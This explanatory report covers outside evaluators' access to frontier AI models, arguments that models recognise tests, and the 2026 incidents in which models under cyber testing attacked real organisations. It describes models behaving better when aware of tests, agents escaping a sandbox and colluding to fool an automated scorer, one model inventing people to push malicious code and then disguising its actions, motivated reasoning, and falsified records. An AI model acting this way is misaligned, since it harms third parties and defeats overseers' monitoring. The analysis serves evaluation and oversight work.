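AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to give outsiders access to their models, and how much. The organisations that ask for access include Apollo Research; METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable models; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their access often lasts only days and is usually limited to what the model writes. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that this was no longer enough, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them.

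### What developers provide

Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators usually get only black-box access, sometimes including the chain of thought. Evaluators also receive little technical information and often cannot verify it. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives an evaluator little chance to rerun a test that gave a strange result or to design a new one for that model.

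OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes somewhat better access to GPT-5. Outsiders received early versions of the model and some of the company's own test results. Those testing for cybersecurity and biological risks could compare versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the chain of thought directly. All of this is still AL1 model access, the shallowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels. OpenAI normally offers only models intended for public use and gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it, so in practice OpenAI judges what an evaluation requires.

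METR's test of GPT-5 suggests that even this level of access can be useful. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, although METR had to trust OpenAI to answer truthfully.

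AISI has also tested models with reduced safeguards. In 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity challenge 43 times without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Less is public about CAISI's access. OpenAI says it works with both but doesn't describe what either receives.

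Sometimes a developer does the testing itself and asks outsiders to review it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure after their feedback and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations. Reviewers can catch a badly designed test this way, but they can miss a mistake in how the developer ran it.

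OpenAI also requires evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements and get its written approval before publishing, which it says protects confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts it has published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI has approved reports by METR and Apollo Research, among others, but readers can't tell what an evaluator left out to get approval. OpenAI also offers to pay its evaluators, though payment never depends on the results, and some decline it.

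### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research is mainly concerned with tests for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. These tests look for deception, among other things, and a deceptive model might behave well precisely because it has recognised the test. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and behave differently as a result.
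2. Their outputs, including the chain of thought, may not reveal this.
3. Their internals can reveal it, and evaluators who can alter those internals can reduce its effect.
4. Outside evaluators therefore need access to the internals.

There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests. According to their developers' reports, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all produced text speculating that they might be in a test. But a model could do this without changing its behaviour.

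To find out whether reasoning about being tested affects a model's behaviour, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

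Removing the reasoning and inserting it had opposite effects. Any edit might disturb a model's reasoning in ways unrelated to tests, but such a disturbance probably doesn't explain this result, since it could account for a change in only one direction. The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers used different samples of o3's behaviour, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare.

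In the unedited test, o3 acted covertly in 13.2% of cases. If its behaviour without the test reasoning is the better guide to real use, that figure understates the rate of covert action by almost half. An evaluator with ordinary access would then have found covert actions but underestimated how common they were. The experiment covered only one model, and the effect could be larger or smaller in later ones.

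### Test awareness that a model does not write down

The o3 experiment supports giving evaluators access to the raw chain of thought and permission to edit it. It does not show that they need access to activations, because o3's test awareness was visible in its chain of thought. The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic used probes, which are simple statistical detectors for patterns in a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on contrasting sets of prompts, such as those resembling tests and those resembling real use, and look for a pattern that separates them. They can then check for that pattern while the model works on other tasks. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into readable text.

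With these methods, Anthropic found that in 6.5% of cases Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't say so. It said so in only 0.8% of cases, so someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness.

These figures are less reliable than the ones for o3. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test, but they have no independent record of unspoken awareness to check a probe against. The probe may be responding to a superficial feature that test prompts share. In separate work with natural language autoencoders, which also translate activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness 16% of the time. That work may have covered different models or tasks, but some of the gap could also come from the method of measurement.

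Unspoken test awareness matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns associated with test awareness. It found some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Apollo Research gives no figures for the increase, and suppressing part of a model's internal state can have side effects. The evidence that unspoken awareness distorts test results is therefore suggestive but weaker than the evidence from o3.

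### What the developers' role in these studies implies

The studies required quite different kinds of access, and all of them needed a developer to carry out the work or allow it.

| Finding | Who did the work | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Several models mention that they may be in a test | Developers | Chain of thought |
| o3 acts covertly more often without reasoning about tests | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Permission to edit the chain of thought |
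| Mythos Preview shows test awareness that it does not put into words | Anthropic | Activations |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview misbehave somewhat more when researchers suppress test awareness | Anthropic | Permission to change activations |

A developer could take this as evidence that outsiders don't need deeper access. Anthropic looked for an awkward result, found it and voluntarily made it public. OpenAI also voluntarily let an outside organisation take part in the o3 experiment.

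Apollo Research draws the opposite conclusion. If developers need these methods to interpret their own tests, an outside evaluator without them has worse evidence. Anthropic's work shows that a model's internals can reveal something its outputs don't, but it doesn't show that an outsider has to be the one to examine them.

The argument also needs the premise that the public and governments should not have to take a developer's word for how its models behave, which seems reasonable. Anthropic chose the prompts for its probes, decided what counted as test awareness and could have kept the result to itself. A less scrupulous company could run the same study, find a much higher rate of test awareness and say nothing. Voluntary cooperation by some companies is also weak evidence about the rest.

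### The demand for access parity

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be guaranteed at least the access it asks for, from the raw chain of thought to activations. Developers should provide activations by default if there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or is sandbagging, even when the model rarely mentions tests.

In addition to this minimum, access parity requires giving outside evaluators access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators had. For example, Anthropic suppressed test awareness when it tested Mythos Preview, so outsiders testing that model should be able to do the same. The minimum is still needed because parity alone would not entitle outsiders to examine activations if the developer's staff never did.

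A developer may still withhold a form of access if it can show that outsiders don't need it, or that an alternative would let them run equally good tests for loss of control. The developer has to justify the refusal, as a platform owner does under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act. The phrase "functionally equivalent" also gives developers some flexibility. For example, a developer might run an evaluator's probe on its own computers and return the results without handing over any activations.

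Apollo Research does not say who would decide whether a developer's justification was good enough. It suggests that governments could put the standard into guidance under the EU's AI Act or into the rules for buying AI systems. Until a government does so, each developer would judge its own justification.

Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier AI labs on testing before release, so it would also be among the first to benefit from deeper access. That is a reason to examine its demands carefully, but much of its evidence comes from developers, who have less to gain from this conclusion.

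### The developers' replies

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, sets out the industry's position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Internal teams know their systems far better, while outsiders contribute independence, specialist knowledge and different methods.

Apollo Research could accept all of that, since its call for outside evaluators to have the same access as internal ones assumes that internal ones exist. It disagrees with the Frontier Model Forum over who sets the depth of access. The Forum describes developers choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and recommends giving outsiders only the minimum information necessary. Apollo Research would start from the access the developer's own staff used and require the developer to justify anything less.

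Developers worry about confidentiality because a thorough test can expose training data or techniques that competitors want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would also help malicious actors. This risk is a strong reason not to publish the information, but a weaker one for withholding it from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic cites the risk as the reason for showing evaluators what it cannot show the public.

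The security objection is harder to answer with a contract, because an honest evaluator can still be hacked. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to prove they can handle privileged access before they receive it, which seems fair as long as developers apply the same test to everyone.

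Deeper access also takes up developers' staff time, and a longer test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators and agreeing on standard procedures, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every test from scratch. They would also vary the depth of access with the model. A minor update might need only black-box testing, while white-box access might suit a model with a sudden jump in capability. These measures answer much of the objection about staff time and delays, though someone still has to decide which updates are minor.

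Perhaps the most serious difficulty for Apollo Research's case is the limits of the tools. A probe detects the pattern it was trained to find, so it can miss a model's test awareness when that awareness takes another form. Apollo Research argues that training suppresses signals in a model's activations less easily than it suppresses the model's words. That may be true, but a developer could still train a model until a probe stopped detecting anything, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model no longer recognized tests or the probe had stopped working.

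Activations are an imperfect signal, but they can still reveal a problem that doesn't show in the model's outputs. Because the signal is imperfect, an evaluator shouldn't treat a probe that finds nothing as proof of safety, and time and documentation become more important. An evaluator who receives activations for a week, with no account of how the developer built and checked its own probes, may learn very little from them.

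### METR's October 2026 review

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The 186-page report raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

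METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed on 20 October. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

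Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

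The unpublished examples therefore changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring but not their overall verdict, so someone who read only the public version could have reached the right conclusion partly for the wrong reason. The reason matters because it affects how long the verdict will hold. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, it might stay low as models improve, but if it is low because models aren't yet capable enough to do great harm, the next model could raise it.

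However, the review is better evidence for access to documents than for access to activations, because the reviewers learned about the monitoring by reading a fuller version of a report, without examining a model's internals. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work and may not show how they perform under stress.

METR had seen Anthropic's unpublished material before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) later reviewed a report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) read additional non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately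 support this conclusion. Privileged access does not seem to have made METR unwilling to criticise Anthropic.

Other developers besides Anthropic have shared such material. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, with participation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In its progress report that June, METR (2026) said the depth of its access let it put limits on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects.

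### Access to training runs

Anthropic claims in its report that how it trained its models is somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. An outsider who sees only the finished model, or only the report, can do little to check this. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders assess training runs as well as finished models.

Access to training could help outside evaluators tell whether a model that does well on a company's alignment tests has simply learned to game them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) observes that this is hard to tell from the test results. Even the model's activations may not settle the question. An evaluator with versions of the model saved at different stages of training could look for the point at which its scores improved, and check whether its behaviour in unfamiliar situations improved too. If only the scores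 improved, training might have taught the model little more than how to pass the tests.

Developers would probably consider access to a whole training run more sensitive than anything else evaluators ask for. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it cannot share publicly, and a competitor could learn much of how to build the model from a record of the whole run. Evaluators would also have to start work months before a release, whereas they now often get only days.

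### Deeper access, fewer published details

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors can, according to Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site 日本時事新聞. This comes close to the parity Apollo Research wants, but it covers only one evaluator at one developer, which offered the access voluntarily.

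The first results appeared on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's private report was less certain than the public one on a closely related point. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used data in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.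 The public statement was consistent with these figures, but it gave readers little idea of how close to a doubling Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

METR published its own assessment of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and explains in the assessment that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

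Those terms are more informative than a silent veto, because readers at least know that something is missing. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points where they would most want to check it. Deeper access gave METR better evidence than it had for the October review, which rested on a single document and had no redactions, but it left the public with less of the evidence to examine.

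In September, before either review appeared, Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only verdicts, nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Open evidence would also let developers learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and companies would probably show much less to an evaluator that refused to allow any.

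Preparing records for an outside evaluator can also uncover problems before the evaluator reads them. In summer 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases in which they had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth case in a set of records that the search had missed.

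## The 2026 accidents in outside AI testing

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each found that AI models had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. The largest accident happened inside OpenAI. Anthropic's cases happened at an outside testing company, and AISI's happened in its own test environment. As with the CrowdStrike outage two years earlier, the harm came from work meant to improve safety.

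In each test, a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. The developers' filters against hacking were off, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, runs such tests for several AI developers. Anthropic's instructions told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew the machines were online.

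Anthropic began its review of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own accident on 21 July. The three incidents it found involved six runs and compromised three real organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
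- Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers download from. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

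In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

The rate of six runs in 141,006 is a poor guide to how often a model will attack outsiders when it can, because many of those runs may never have reached the internet. At AISI, where every run had internet access, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs.

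Irregular's mistake also affected other developers. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, again because a fictional target shared the site's name. According to OpenAI (2026), the model had found and used credentials for operating the site, but Irregular had not identified any effect beyond the site's own data. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation in Irregular's tests.

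### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its models internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a real attacker's. As a trusted partner, it could also switch off the developers' cyber filters. In late July, it was comparing two practice networks by running seven models on them, in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

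In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to deceive other real people and their AI tools. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

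GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. It used a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, signed up for outside services, and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI reports that the server did not work as intended and that there is no evidence anyone else's system contacted it.

The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

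The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and, within about an hour, stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day it disabled all access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI reacted quickly to the alert, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs themselves, so the actions continued for up to three days.

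### OpenAI's own accident

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Unlike Irregular's environment, this one did block direct internet access. The models could install software only through an internal service, and OpenAI (2026) explains that they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service.

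The models also used the service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended each agent (a running copy of a model) to work alone. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

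OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had found a way out again (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Before OpenAI stopped them, agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure.

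This was probably the most serious of the accidents, since the models defeated real barriers and worked together on a large scale. No outside evaluator ran the test, so excluding outsiders would not have prevented it. But outside testing adds its own risk, because two organisations have to agree on how to set up the environment. Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check what the other had assumed.

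### The causes

Internet access was the most direct cause of the incidents at Irregular and AISI. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline, as it intended. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". But the Hugging Face incident shows that a capable model may get out of an environment that looks closed.

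Reduced safeguards contributed to all of the accidents. Anthropic later found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked the three main incidents at Irregular. People other than testers also use models without this protection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without those filters to invited organisations for defensive security work.

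This danger varies with the kind of privileged access. Reading a model's activations or chain of thought gives the model no new way to act. The accidents happened because testers let unfiltered models act for many hours on machines that could reach the internet.

Unclear instructions made matters worse. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag and included the false statement that the model had no internet access. A model that believed this had some reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. AISI's prompt listed the networks the models could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

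Some tasks were also impossible, or seemed so. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents went beyond the intended scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

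Nobody at Irregular, AISI or OpenAI stopped the first harmful action as it happened. Anthropic now has live monitors that it says reliably catch this sort of behaviour. But when it tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards, they missed the Mythos 5 incident at Irregular because they accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

### The models' own choices

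In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time and without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless about possible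 harm.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

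On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the AISI incident. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), started from the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the situation.

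When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Those three runs are alarming, but the instruction also appears to have prevented 22 attacks that the clarifications alone had not. This supports putting explicit prohibitions in the prompt, even if evaluators can't fully rely on them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) draws the stricter conclusion that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

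When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting it. For example, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the testers had invented the person. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task.

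They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or less.

Newer Anthropic models may really behave better, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. In Anthropic's own simulation, where the task had no legitimate solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, and Mythos 5 in 80%. The two studies counted different actions in different scenarios, so neither study's rates reliably indicate how often a model would do this in real use.

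*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5's conduct severe in its October study of the AISI incident. This conduct was worse in one respect than that at Irregular, where Anthropic had found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

AISI's researchers could read the full chain of thought of every model they studied, which they consider crucial to understanding the incident. They suspected that training had favoured models whose reasoning helps them complete tasks, but they lacked the information about training to check this. Anthropic examined its training and could not identify a single root cause. It found some biased reasoning during training, but no increase as training progressed.

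### METR's investigations

METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period and questions they could examine and could redact any non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text.

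The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this influenced how they drafted and edited theirs. But they stand by their conclusions, including some uncomfortable ones. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, so even an investigator with every record can't assume each one is accurate.

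Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks to investigate the incidents at Irregular, with an option to extend, and to let its staff share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its records for an independent review. METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation yet.

### Who was responsible

Several organisations controlled different parts of the tests, which makes responsibility harder to assign than in the CrowdStrike case.

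| | Irregular (Anthropic's cases) | AISI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | Irregular built the scenarios; Anthropic supplied the prompt | AISI | OpenAI, using ExploitGym |
| Who ran the environment | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
| Who removed the safeguards | Anthropic | AISI, with the developers' permission | OpenAI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Restricted, but the models got out |
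| Who first noticed | Anthropic, months after the earliest case | AISI, within three days | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack on its systems |
| Who told those affected | Anthropic | AISI, partly through GitHub, the site that hosted the project | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |

Irregular was responsible for the network it ran, but Anthropic chose to test models without filters there and could have checked the connection first. Both companies could also have reviewed the records sooner. Irregular correctly stressed in its statement that the incidents involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", which makes the failure look more preventable.

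Anthropic took the larger share of responsibility in public. In July, it promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a commitment to improve and not an admission of legal liability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) went further in August, acknowledging that the company's earlier security drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

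AISI had more control over its test than Irregular, because it chose both to open the network and to switch off the filters. It admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The developers still shared some responsibility because they allowed those conditions, which is presumably why OpenAI's later review covers how it assesses requests for internet access and lower safeguards.

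The Record reported that the accidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. But there is little public legal analysis of who would have to pay. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler treats the legal framework as unsettled and concentrates on evidence and notice. It warns that the party that caused an incident usually holds the most important records and may not look at them until something else prompts a search. That can delay a victim's own duty to report a breach and make a claim harder to prove.

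Lowenstein Sandler also claims that the affected companies did not detect the activity themselves, but Hugging Face did. The claim is true of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July. The firm advises companies to check whether their contracts with AI developers and evaluators require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's test environment.

A contract of that kind helps only a company that already deals with the developer or evaluator. Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike, although it limited what Delta could recover. An organisation that a model attacks by accident may have no connection with anyone involved in the test. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular would normally neither cap their liability to that organisation nor entitle it to prompt notice. Regulators may also become involved, since Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the European Commission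 planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What changed, and who kept access

A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new way to contain them. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and by October such access was no longer standard in its cyber tests. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions.

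Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under new rules. Any organisation that tests such a model with reduced cyber safeguards must now:

- keep the environment offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
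- tell the model what it may and may not do, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not a claim that might be false; and
- monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

These rules address most of the causes of the accidents at Irregular and AISI. They also require extra time and equipment, which could be hard for small evaluators to provide. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, as access parity would suggest it should.

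On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees on their scope and learns of incidents. It said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, but did not say whether any evaluator would get less access. For its own research, it announced more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring of models' reasoning.

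Evaluators do not seem to have lost access to models for long. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, with the cyber filters off, and METR began its employee-like access to Anthropic in October. The main restriction has limited what the models themselves can reach during a test.

That restriction makes test results harder to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI used a tool in which another AI system simulated the whole environment, so GPT-6 Astra could not affect anything real. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that in 89% of runs the model's reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated. AISI therefore can't be sure that GPT-6 Astra would have attacked at the same rate on the real internet.

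## Ways to give deep access without handing over the model

The models in the July 2026 accidents did harm by acting on real systems. AI developers also fear that someone will use an evaluator's access to learn how to build a model or to steal one. A company cannot recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then posted the complete model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

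Evaluators still have reason to ask for access to a model's internals, because its answers may not show that it has recognised a test. Several groups have therefore designed ways for evaluators to study a model as it runs while the developer keeps the weights.

### The RUSI taskforce's risk matrix

RUSI convened a taskforce to work out which types of access create which dangers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) published the results in May in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google funded the project and has an interest in the findings because evaluators want access to its models. The report covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators, who may have legal powers that private evaluators lack. It concentrates on human attackers and human error, so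 it offers little help with models that break out of a test on their own.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first one's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
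- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards with carefully written input, leaving the model unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive information gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login or key.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

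The matrix adds weaponisation, in which someone uses the model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. It rates a risk as high if the access is a main route to the attack, medium if the access clearly helps, and low if it helps only indirectly. It gives no rating where a risk does not apply to a type of access.

| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
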